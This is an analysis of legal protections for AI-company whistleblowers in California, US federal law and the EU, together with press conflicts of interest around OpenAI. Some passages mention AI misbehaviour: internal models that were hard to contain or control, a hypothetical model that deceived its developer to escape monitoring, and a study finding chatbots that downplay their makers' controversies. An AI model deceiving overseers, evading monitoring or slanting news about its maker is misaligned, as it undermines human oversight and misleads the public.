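The dismissals' effect on other employees is hard to measure because people who decide to keep quiet leave no record of it. Open dissent was common beforehand. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. If far fewer signed a similar petition now, or if reports to the company's hotline fell sharply, that would suggest staff had become afraid. OpenAI has the hotline numbers and could publish them without naming anyone.

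Fear probably affects some employees more than others. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) describes leading researchers who are paid hundreds of millions of dollars and have considerable freedom to speak. A company that dismisses one of them may see a competitor hire them, but junior staff don't have that protection. Fear might also harm ordinary work long before the press reports any damage, for example if an employee who used to send METR a quick technical answer now waits a week for permission.

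On November 24, 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

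OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Neither company disputed in its response that employees are afraid. It is harder to judge how many employees share the fear and how well the test results support it, because the public has no access to the models.

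## Which disclosures the law protects

House Democrats called the three researchers OpenAI dismissed "apparent whistleblowers", but the label carries no legal protection. The United States has no general law that stops private employers from punishing whistleblowers. It has a patchwork of state laws, court decisions and federal statutes for particular industries, such as railways and food packing, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal research group. Each statute sets conditions on who can claim protection, what they may report and who may receive the report, and limits what they can win if the employer retaliates. An employee who reports a serious danger can still lose the case by failing to meet one of these conditions.

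### California's general whistleblower law

LawAI considers section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code the most important existing protection for frontier AI employees, since most of them work in the state. It protects employees in any industry who have reasonable cause to believe that their information reveals a violation of a federal, state or local law or regulation, even if they turn out to be wrong. They can report it to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. The section also covers testimony to a public body holding an inquiry.

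Section 1102.5 doesn't cover contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* pointed out in early 2026. It also doesn't protect employees who report dangers that break no law. Suppose a company's own tests show that a model gives excellent help to someone making a biological weapon, and the company releases it anyway. If no law forbids the release, an employee who warns the government has no claim under the section when the company dismisses her.

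### What SB 53 added and what late amendments removed

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's AI safety law, on September 29, 2025. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two such developers, OpenAI and xAI, though others have probably passed the threshold since then with newer, larger models.

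The law protects some employees who report a danger even if nobody has broken a law. The danger must be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk. Under the definitions reproduced by FindLaw, that means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute in one of these ways:

- it gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
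- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it escapes the control of its developer or user.

A cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help therefore doesn't qualify, however much damage it does.

Only a "covered employee" can rely on this part of the law. The term means someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It could be read narrowly to include only part of the safety team, or broadly to include everyone who works on information security, since these incidents include harmful theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work). LawAI expects that a court may have to decide.

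Early drafts of the bill also covered contractors, board members and corporate officers. San Francisco Public Press found that lawmakers replaced dozens of lines between September 2 and 5, 2025, and narrowed the protected group to employees in safety roles. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, said he couldn't recall the details, and his office would not identify who had taken part in the negotiations. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, the nonprofit that OpenAI had subpoenaed, said AI companies had lobbied Wiener's team over the risk to their reputations and trade secrets. Encode co-sponsored the bill, and Gandhi defended the compromise, arguing that more people would misuse a broader law.

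The enacted law is broader than an earlier draft in other ways. The draft that LawAI examined in 2025 required a risk to more than 100 people. It also banned company policies against whistleblowing but did not mention contracts, so individual non-disclosure agreements might have escaped the ban. The final section, also on FindLaw, expressly covers contracts.

Covered employees may report a danger from a foreseeable risk, so they can give a warning before anyone is hurt. San Francisco Public Press therefore overstated the law's weakness when it reported that employees generally have no protection until harm has occurred. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" do require actual harm, but that term helps define which employees are covered rather than what they may report.

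SB 53 also helps employees outside the safety team, because it made some safety failures illegal. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and avoid materially false statements about it. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a reasonably suspected breach of these duties, whatever her job, because a breach would violate the law. For employees, this makes the late amendments less damaging than they first appear.

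Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly updates to officers and directors, except any accused in the report.

Lawyers disagree about the remedies for retaliation under California's SB 53. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) told employers that staff could sue for damages and that the attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* called the remedies ambiguous and criticised the lack of compensatory and punitive damages. The whistleblower section provides for court orders and legal fees and preserves remedies under other laws, but it doesn't list damages or set a fine. LawAI therefore appears to be right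 that the $1 million ceiling belongs to other parts of SB 53 and that retaliation carries the Labor Code's ordinary maximum of $10,000. That maximum is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in sales.

### Federal securities law

Two federal statutes protect insiders who report that a company has misled its investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud or a breach of SEC rules to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company went public in November 2026. OpenAI's staff generally won't have it until their company is listed.

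The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private companies, but it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. The Supreme Court confirmed this limit in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), when it ruled against an executive who had complained only to his managers. An employee who goes to the SEC and suffers retaliation can recover double back pay. The act also created the whistleblower awards and is the basis for Rule 21F-17, which Stephen Kohn invoked against OpenAI's exit agreements.

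Neither statute protects an employee who goes straight to the press. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), two auditors lost their jobs after talking to a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in Boeing's financial controls. The federal appeals court that covers California ruled against them because Sarbanes-Oxley protects disclosures only to the recipients it lists, and it doesn't list reporters.

### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

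U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues, three Republicans and three Democrats in all, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on May 15, 2025. House members introduced a companion bill the same day, and AIP's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* lists six Democratic co-sponsors and one Republican.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced system. They could also report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Unlike SB 53, the bill sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

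A person who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. Successful claimants would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration, as Meta's severance agreement did with Sarah Wynn-Williams. But double back pay may deter companies less than it seems to, because courts normally deduct what a dismissed worker earns elsewhere. A well-known researcher whom a competitor hires within weeks might recover little.

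The bill appears to have made little progress. The bill-tracking page *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (wtfvote.us) shows no action since the Senate referred the bill to committee on the day it was introduced. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) called this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. Neither version appears to have become law by early December. If Congress passes neither before its session ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to start again, although Democrats will then control both houses and the bill has backers in both parties.

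### The European Union

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 sets minimum standards that member states write into their own laws. It covers workers, contractors, shareholders, directors, volunteers, job applicants and former staff. It also protects relatives and colleagues whom an employer might punish in the whistleblower's place. LawAI noted that SB 53 lacks this protection for relatives, which matters in the San Francisco area because both members of a couple often work in AI.

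To be protected, the person must report a breach of EU law in one of the fields that the Directive lists. Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends the Directive to breaches of that Act from August 2, 2026. The AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a reckless release may be illegal. Insiders in Europe therefore have less need for a separate right to report dangers, but they still lack protection if a danger falls outside the rules.

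Employees can report inside the company or go directly to an authority. They can also go public if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and one of these conditions applies:

- They have reported to an authority, and it has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases.
- They reasonably believe that the breach may be "an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for example because the damage would be irreversible.
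- They reasonably believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or has little chance of working, perhaps because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company.

The Directive's preamble gives the media, elected officials and civil society organisations as examples of whom a person might tell in a public disclosure.

American law gives most federal employees a comparable general right, but not private employees. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to cut security on overnight flights. The government dismissed him, but in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the Whistleblower Protection Act could protect his disclosure because no statute specifically prohibited it. That law would not protect an OpenAI engineer who told a reporter about an equally serious danger.

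The Directive would probably not help her either, because it works through the national laws of EU countries. She could write to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models, but that would do little to stop OpenAI from dismissing her in San Francisco.

### Who may receive a disclosure

Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* counts a disclosure to anyone outside the company and the relevant government bodies as public. A private conversation with a safety organisation such as METR is therefore in the same category as a newspaper interview.

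The table assumes that both the employee and the subject of the report qualify under each law.

| Law | Employer | Regulator | Legislature | Outside safety group | Press |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Yes | Yes | Testimony to an inquiry; otherwise unclear | No | No |
| SB 53, for catastrophic risks | Yes | State attorney general or a federal authority | Unclear for Congress | No | No |
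| Sarbanes-Oxley, for listed companies | Yes | Federal agencies | Congress | No | No |
| Dodd-Frank | Only after a report to the SEC | SEC | Only after a report to the SEC | No | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Yes | Yes | Congress | No | No |
| EU Directive, for breaches of the AI Act | Yes | Yes | If the conditions for going public apply | If the conditions for going public apply | If the conditions for going public apply |

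It is unclear whether SB 53 protects disclosures to Congress, because the law doesn't define "federal authority" and LawAI warned that the term may not include members of Congress.

A company may still be able to sue an employee over its trade secrets even if the law protects her from dismissal. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity from such suits if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee can therefore show documents to her own lawyer before deciding what to do. But the immunity doesn't cover reporting a danger that she knows to be legal, or giving documents to a reporter.

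Judges have also created some protection. They may let an employee sue over a dismissal that violates a clear public policy, but LawAI cautioned that even a lawyer often can't predict the result.

### Three disclosures compared

Suppose an OpenAI employee discovers that the chief executive is promoting a deal with a company he partly owns. Such deals can be legal. If she merely thinks this one looks bad, none of the American laws in the table protects her, even if she tells only her manager. OpenAI's whistleblowing policy may cover her report, but she may not be able to enforce the policy in court.

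She has more protection if she reasonably believes that he illegally hid his interest from investors. Section 1102.5 then protects a report to her manager, and Dodd-Frank adds protection if she goes to the SEC. If she writes to a senator instead, she probably has no protection under either law, whereas an Anthropic employee in the same position could rely on Sarbanes-Oxley. Neither employee could safely go to a newspaper, so any OpenAI employee who told the Wall Street Journal about the Helion proposal took a risk.

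An Anthropic employee who objects to a lawful investment by a Gulf state has no violation to report, so she can't use section 1102.5 or the EU Directive. The investment itself also doesn't meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. The proposed federal Act covers dangers to national security only if they come from how someone develops, deploys or uses AI, and buying shares is none of these. She could qualify for protection if poor security let the investor's staff copy a model, or if the company had skipped a compulsory filing with CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments. These laws didn't protect whoever gave WIRED Dario Amodei's message about Gulf money, because the message revealed no apparent violation and went to the press.

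A third employee gives METR test results which show that a model has deceived its developer to escape monitoring. No American law in the table protects this disclosure, even though a regulator may need the results. If she works on safety and believes the model poses a catastrophic danger, SB 53 would protect her for sending the same results to California's attorney general. Whatever her job, section 1102.5 would protect her for sending them there if she reasonably believed that the company had illegally failed to report the incident.

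This gap could matter to Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed. According to Koch, Balesni said the company had lost trust in him for "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Even if OpenAI admitted in court that this was the reason, he would probably still have no claim under these statutes.

### Whether the law should protect disclosures to outside groups

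Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, wrote in response to the dismissals that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations and that such disclosures "probably shouldn't be" protected, Nolan reported. He said he would withhold judgement until he knew what the employees had shared and with whom, and he did not defend OpenAI.

LawAI's guide to whistleblower legislation gives reasons for limiting who may receive company secrets. If the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a competitor's model weights or research methods by hiring one of its employees. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. A private safety group may handle secrets carefully, but a law would have to define which groups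 qualify, and a competitor or foreign intelligence service could set up its own.

Advocates of broader protection stress that many AI dangers are not yet illegal. Sayidali and colleagues wrote that if an employee had foreseen the Hugging Face breach and warned the government, it is unclear whether the law would have protected her. They would let employees report any "substantial and specific" danger, a standard that federal whistleblower law has used for decades. They wrote that states mostly protect only reports of illegal conduct, with New York as an exception, but LawAI found the same kind of protection in Illinois.

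This is a strong argument for widening what employees may report, but it doesn't address Bullock's objection, which is about who may receive the information. The two sides largely agree on what employees should be able to report. LawAI also wants to protect reports of serious dangers that break no law, and suggests a designated government office or hotline to keep trade secrets safe.

Both sides also want to protect evaluators who report what they find. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) would extend whistleblower protection to outside firms that assess AI risks. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* argued that such organisations are well placed to oversee models because they don't face an employee's conflicting incentives. These proposals would protect METR if it took a concern to the government, but not an OpenAI employee who took one to METR.

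The best reason to let employees go public is that the government may be unable to act. LawAI acknowledged that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene over a catastrophic risk if nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. An employee could follow the rules and keep her job without the company changing what it does. In 2024 the Right to Warn letter asked companies to tolerate public disclosure after other routes had failed, and the EU put a similar idea into law. LawAI listed as one of SB 53's limitations that it does not protect employees who go public, even when danger is imminent.

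A conditional right like the EU's would address much of Bullock's concern. A competitor couldn't use it to collect secrets at will, because an employee would normally have to report to an authority first or show an emergency. But a judge would still decide afterwards whether the danger was imminent, so a cautious employee might keep quiet.

This question will soon matter more because of private auditors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House task force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. An employee who tells an auditor more than her company wants would not be reporting to the government. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, so telling them would probably count as telling a federal authority. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, rely on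 independent organisations instead, and would need their own clause to protect employees who speak to those organisations.

### Proving retaliation

Even an employee whose report is protected must connect it to her punishment. Under SB 53, she must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by the much stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. The proposed federal Act and Sarbanes-Oxley divide the burden similarly. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. The EU Directive is even more generous to whistleblowers, because it presumes retaliation once a person shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm.

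These rules help employees, but the company still holds most of the evidence. Sayidali and colleagues cited Ryan Beiermeister, the OpenAI vice president who lost her job after opposing the "adult mode" feature, and wrote that almost no one could prove retaliation. A lawyer would look for messages between the people who chose to dismiss her, the date OpenAI received the sex discrimination complaint against her, and records of how it had treated others accused of similar conduct. Her case would be weak if the complaint came before her objections and OpenAI usually dismissed people for such conduct, but much stronger if managers discussed removing her before anyone complained.

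Even with better proof of OpenAI's motive, she would still need to show that her disclosure was about a subject the law covers. Children's exposure to erotic conversations is a serious concern, but SB 53 doesn't count it as a catastrophic risk. To use section 1102.5, she would have to show that she reasonably believed the feature would break a specific law.

A case can take years, so SB 53 lets an employee ask for a temporary court order in the meantime. She must show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would discourage other employees from speaking up. The company can't suspend the order by appealing. But unlike the proposed federal Act, SB 53 doesn't ban arbitration agreements, so an employee who has signed one may have to argue her main claim in private.

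Anonymous reporting makes retaliation less likely but harder to prove, because a company can say it didn't know who had made the report. LawAI warned that companies could probably work out who had used SB 53's internal channel, especially if they opened it only to the small group of covered employees. The law doesn't explicitly forbid them to try. An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief. An honest employee who misjudges the evidence could therefore use the channel as the law intends, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company dismisses her.

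## Limits of the press: access, money, rivals and error

An employee who takes a story about OpenAI to a newspaper gives up most of her legal protection. The newspaper may also have a conflict of interest, since some publishers sell their articles to OpenAI and others are suing it. A few newsrooms have reporters covering AI whose pay comes from charities that are worried about AI.

### Licensing deals with OpenAI

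A content-licensing deal lets an AI company use a publisher's articles in chatbot answers, and sometimes for training, usually in exchange for money. OpenAI has signed about 40, according to Press Gazette. Publishers may be less critical of AI companies that are also their customers.

The Wall Street Journal and The New Yorker published the most damaging investigations of Altman while their owners had deals with OpenAI. News Corp, which owns the Journal, signed its deal in May 2024. According to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *OpenAI to start using news content from News Corp*, the Journal put the deal's value at more than $250 million over five years, so it should run until 2029. In the announcement on OpenAI's site, News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, called Altman and his team "principled partners". Within two weeks, the Journal published its first investigation of Altman's outside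 investments, and in April 2026 it reported his Helion proposal.

Condé Nast, which owns The New Yorker, signed a partnership with OpenAI in August 2024. OpenAI's (2024) announcement gave no end date, but Condé Nast's chief executive called the partnership "multi-year" in a staff memo reproduced in TheWrap's *Condé Nast Partners With OpenAI to Let ChatGPT Surface Work*. That should mean at least two years, so the deal was almost certainly still running when The New Yorker published its profile of Altman on April 6, 2026.

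So the deals did not silence either title. But this is an easy test of press independence. News Corp takes in more than $8 billion a year, so $50 million a year from OpenAI is small, and both titles rely on their reputation for investigations. A struggling paper might behave differently, and nobody can count the stories that editors decided not to pursue. A better test would compare how outlets with and without deals covered the same events, before and after signing.

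Local papers provide a little more evidence. In 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft gave five American news organisations $500,000 each to hire an AI fellow, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). Two of the five, Newsday and The Seattle Times, later sued both companies, according to the blog post *Two more newsrooms are suing OpenAI. It's complicated*. Journalists have also attacked their employers' deals with AI companies in print. GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI* quotes Damon Beres of The Atlantic calling his employer's deal a "devil's bargain".

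Publishers may come to depend on OpenAI for readers more than for cash. Press Gazette noted that the deals also bring prominence and traffic in ChatGPT, and that small and non-English outlets have mostly been shut out. IPPR's *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire* (2026) found that ChatGPT used each of those outlets more than the BBC, and criticised the "murky rules" about which sources AI tools favour. A publisher that fears losing its place in ChatGPT's answers has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has demoted an outlet over a critical story, but an outlet might not know if it had been demoted, because the rules are unclear.

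Chatbots can also affect how readers first hear about a scandal. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compared how favourably different companies' models treated the same news stories about AI companies, and found that some models played down their own makers' controversies. The study's acknowledgements thank Nathan Calvin, the Encode lawyer whom OpenAI subpoenaed, for feedback. That is a reason for a second team to repeat the study, which should be easy because the models are public.

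OpenAI also pays for journalism directly. In July 2026, it promised the American Journalism Project, which funds local news, another $5 million and $3 million in credits. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reported that OpenAI sees such partnerships as part of its mission rather than a commercial necessity. In September, OpenAI (2026) announced a programme with two journalism schools. Google and Facebook ran similar schemes earlier, as CJR noted.

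Software may be the riskiest help that newsrooms accept from AI companies. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, planned to explore an AI system for sorting tips from the public while protecting sources' anonymity, according to The Lenfest Institute's *Five news organizations to join Lenfest Institute AI Collaborative and Fellowship Program*. OpenAI and Microsoft back the fellowship programme. If the system ran on a sponsor's servers, tips about that sponsor would pass through them. Newsrooms can avoid this by running the software on their own machines.

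### TBPN and wealthy owners

On April 2, 2026, OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily live technology talk show popular in Silicon Valley. The Financial Times reported a price in the "low hundreds of millions", which OpenAI would not discuss, according to KQ2. OpenAI (2026) promised that the show would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. Altman wrote that he didn't expect the hosts "to go any easier on us", according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026).

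The same announcement gives reasons to doubt this. TBPN reports to Chris Lehane, the OpenAI executive who advised on setting up Leading the Future, and its staff will help with OpenAI's marketing. The show is also winding down its advertising business, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN in Major Move Into Media*, so it will depend even more on OpenAI for its budget. That dependence may influence the hosts even if they are free to choose any guest.

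Martin Peers of The Information called the promise of independence "irrelevant" because the show was never the kind to run hard-hitting pieces on OpenAI. He is probably right, so the public lost a friendly programme rather than a watchdog. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) defended technology companies that own media, arguing that an owner committed to editorial quality can preserve it. Even so, its author thought the purchase put OpenAI closer to where people form their opinions.

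Ronan Farrow pointed out to The Verge that OpenAI bought the show TBPN just as he and Andrew Marantz were finishing the fact-checking of their New Yorker profile. But OpenAI had already approached it earlier in the year, so the timing is weak evidence that the two were connected.

Jessica Lessin, founder of The Information, compared the purchase with Elon Musk's ownership of X. Musk runs a frontier AI company and owns the network where much of the argument about AI takes place. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, bought the Washington Post in 2013, and Amazon is now one of Anthropic's largest investors. The Post revealed the SEC complaint against OpenAI in 2024, but OpenAI competes with Anthropic, so the paper's coverage of Anthropic would be a better test of its independence.

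### Publishers that are suing OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in late 2023. The Daily News, the Chicago Tribune, Ziff Davis and the Center for Investigative Reporting have since joined the litigation, according to O'Brien and Noveck's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). In July 2026, the plaintiffs accused OpenAI of hiding evidence and asked the judge to punish it. The Trump administration has sided with OpenAI, according to AFP's *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (2026). Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that publishers claiming rights in 10.8 million works were waiting for a ruling in early November.

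The New York Times, which revealed the employees' warnings before the Hugging Face breach, is also suing OpenAI for money. In 2025, Altman pressed the hosts of a Times podcast on stage for their personal opinions of the lawsuit. They declined and said that, as journalists, they were not involved, according to apicciano's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman versus The New York Times*. The newspaper could gain a lot from a verdict, though its reporters would gain little. Readers have more reason to trust the story about the warnings because the reporters had seen the emails and OpenAI did not deny that they existed.

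The lawsuit has also made documents public. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in one unsealed message that publishers face an "existential threat" from AI products that are "largely substitutive". The words are Turley's own, even though the Times has every reason to show the court the messages that hurt OpenAI most.

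### Charities that pay for AI reporters

In autumn 2025, NBC News reported on OpenAI's subpoenas to its nonprofit critics. Tani (2025) revealed in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter. The reporter was a fellow of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places early-career journalists in newsrooms. One of Tarbell's donors is the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and appeared in the story. NBC added a disclosure after the complaint.

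OpenAI was right about the disclosure, because readers should know when a group in a story helps to pay the reporter. But its complaint was not about the facts, and OpenAI's Jason Kwon had publicly defended the subpoenas.

Other critics object to the arrangement itself. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* pointed out that NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, replied that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles", and people at the host newsrooms told Tani that their own editors supervise the fellows. This answers the charge that donors control the stories, but not the charge that they influence which subjects get a reporter, since a charity that pays only for AI reporters will get more AI stories.

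Tani credited the Tarbell fellows with scoops, some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic, but thought editors should hesitate before taking reporters paid by a group with a point of view. He disclosed that his employer, Semafor, had briefly had a Tarbell fellow and ended the agreement before publishing any of the fellow's work. The same caution applies to Transformer, which Tarbell publishes and which has investigated OpenAI's links to Leading the Future.

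### Interviews and early briefings

AI companies choose who interviews the chief executive and who sees a new model before launch, and a reporter who offends them could lose both. Such refusals rarely become public, and there is no well-documented case of a frontier AI company cutting off an outlet over a critical story. Some outlets get exclusives and still publish unfavorable stories. In July 2026, OpenAI executives gave Axios an exclusive on the company's local journalism grant, and in November Axios reported that many OpenAI employees feared the company's strongest models.

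Access to a subject can change a story even if the subject makes no threats. Farrow spent many hours on the phone with Altman and told The Verge that he omitted some material because Altman's arguments had merit or because the material might be sensational even if true. That is how fact-checking should work, but readers can't judge what he left out.

After OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, they would not take reporters' calls, while Altman's side was talking to everyone. Even Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, couldn't find out what had happened. Some investors who fought to bring Altman back later told Farrow that they might have been more worried if they had known the full complaints against him. Others in Silicon Valley kept quiet for years, which Farrow attributed largely to "cowardice", since most of them were wealthy and had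 little to fear.

### How to discount for a source's motive

The people who know AI executives best are often former colleagues who now compete with them. Mowshowitz noted that Holden Karnofsky, whose disputed vote on OpenAI's restructuring appears in the New Yorker profile, is Dario Amodei's brother-in-law. Readers should ask how much more likely a source with such ties would be to make a claim if it were true than if it were false, since the ties alone don't make it false.

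Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that an executive hid a conflict of interest. A rival would probably make the accusation either way, say 90% of the time if it is true and 60% if it is false, so hearing it should raise the reader's estimate only to about 27%. Now suppose the rival produces an internal email that seems to admit the conflict. If such an email would turn up 50% of the time when the accusation is true and 5% when it is false, perhaps because someone misread a joke, it would raise the estimate from 20% to about 71%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the rival's motive matters much less once he hands over a document that others can authenticate.

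A dispute over Anthropic's revenue shows how one interested party can look like two sources. In April 2026, Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told staff in a memo that Anthropic was inflating its annualised revenue by $8 billion. An anonymous source had given Semafor the same figure a week earlier. But Semafor reported that the figure was based on how much OpenAI's revenue would rise if it used Anthropic's accounting method, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. Anthropic counts money that it later passes to its cloud partners as revenue and OpenAI doesn't, and accounting rules allow both methods. Nobody outside the companies could confirm the $8 billion. Platformer's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, so readers can allow for his possible bias too.

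| Source | Reason for caution | What a reader can still rely on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei's notes on Altman | He now runs a competitor | He wrote them before he founded Anthropic |
| Musk's lawyers | Musk wanted damages and Altman's removal | The holdings that Altman confirmed in court |
| Dresser's memo on Anthropic | The companies compete for customers and investors | The two companies count revenue differently |
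| The Times' court filings | The Times wants to win its case | The wording of OpenAI's own messages |

Rivals sometimes spread accusations that have no basis. In September 2025, the broadcaster Tucker Carlson told Altman on air that Suchir Balaji, an OpenAI researcher who had died, "was definitely murdered". San Francisco authorities had found that Balaji died by suicide, though his mother disputes this. Musk, who was then suing OpenAI, amplified the murder claim within hours, according to Fortune (2025), which called it baseless.

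### Two disputed stories

In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Reuters reported that researchers at the company had sent the directors a letter warning of a powerful discovery, and that the letter was one factor in the dismissal. Reuters cited two unnamed people and had not seen the letter. The Verge soon reported that another unnamed person denied the board had received such a letter. In March 2024, OpenAI said in its summary of the WilmerHale review that concerns about safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal.

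The summary came from OpenAI, so it doesn't fully settle the matter. The researchers may also have written something that never reached the board. But Reuters made a specific claim about a document it didn't have. The directors, who could have confirmed or denied it, weren't answering calls, and the story offered a dramatic explanation when people wanted one.

The second dispute concerns how Altman left Y Combinator. Farrow and Marantz wrote that in 2018 its co-founder Paul Graham told people Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting. Graham publicly disputed the article. Mowshowitz concluded that Graham had misdescribed the article and hadn't contradicted what it said. The dispute may arise partly because the story rests on private conversations, which the people involved can honestly remember differently.

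Mowshowitz found the profile mostly fair but thought some of its framing was designed to make things look suspicious. The reporters often present an incident as fact and put the denial in brackets at the end, as with "(Altman doesn't remember this.)" A hurried reader may mistake one person's recollection for an established event.

### The debate after the attack on Altman's home

Early on April 10, 2026, four days after The New Yorker published its profile, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It bounced off, and nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had allegedly gone on to threaten OpenAI's headquarters, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

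Altman linked the attack to the profile in a blog post that day, writing that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". He later withdrew the word "incendiary", which he had used for the article, calling it a "bad word choice" after a "tough day" (The Decoder, *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*). The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan blamed people who warn of AI catastrophe, writing that "doomers" should look at "what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

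Mother Jones (2026) called Altman's suggestion "unsubstantiated". The article doesn't mention that its publisher, the Center for Investigative Reporting, is suing OpenAI, but the description was fair. The known evidence suggests that the profile didn't motivate the suspect. According to court documents cited in TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s weekend*, the suspect carried writings that warned of "our impending extinction", whereas Farrow and Marantz wrote mainly about Altman's honesty.

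Those writings fit Krishnan's explanation better than Altman's. But AI executives have given the same warning for years. In a 2015 post quoted by Platformer, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Platformer argued that journalists had not invented the public's dislike of AI. If the warnings are sincere, asking critics to stop repeating them would keep the public from debating a danger that the companies themselves describe. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, said it was time to think about how to stop people in these debates from becoming extremists.

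Reporters and editors can reduce the danger without softening their findings by leaving out descriptions of executives' homes. The New Yorker profile mentioned the price of Altman's San Francisco house and its panoramic views, which added nothing to the case about his honesty.

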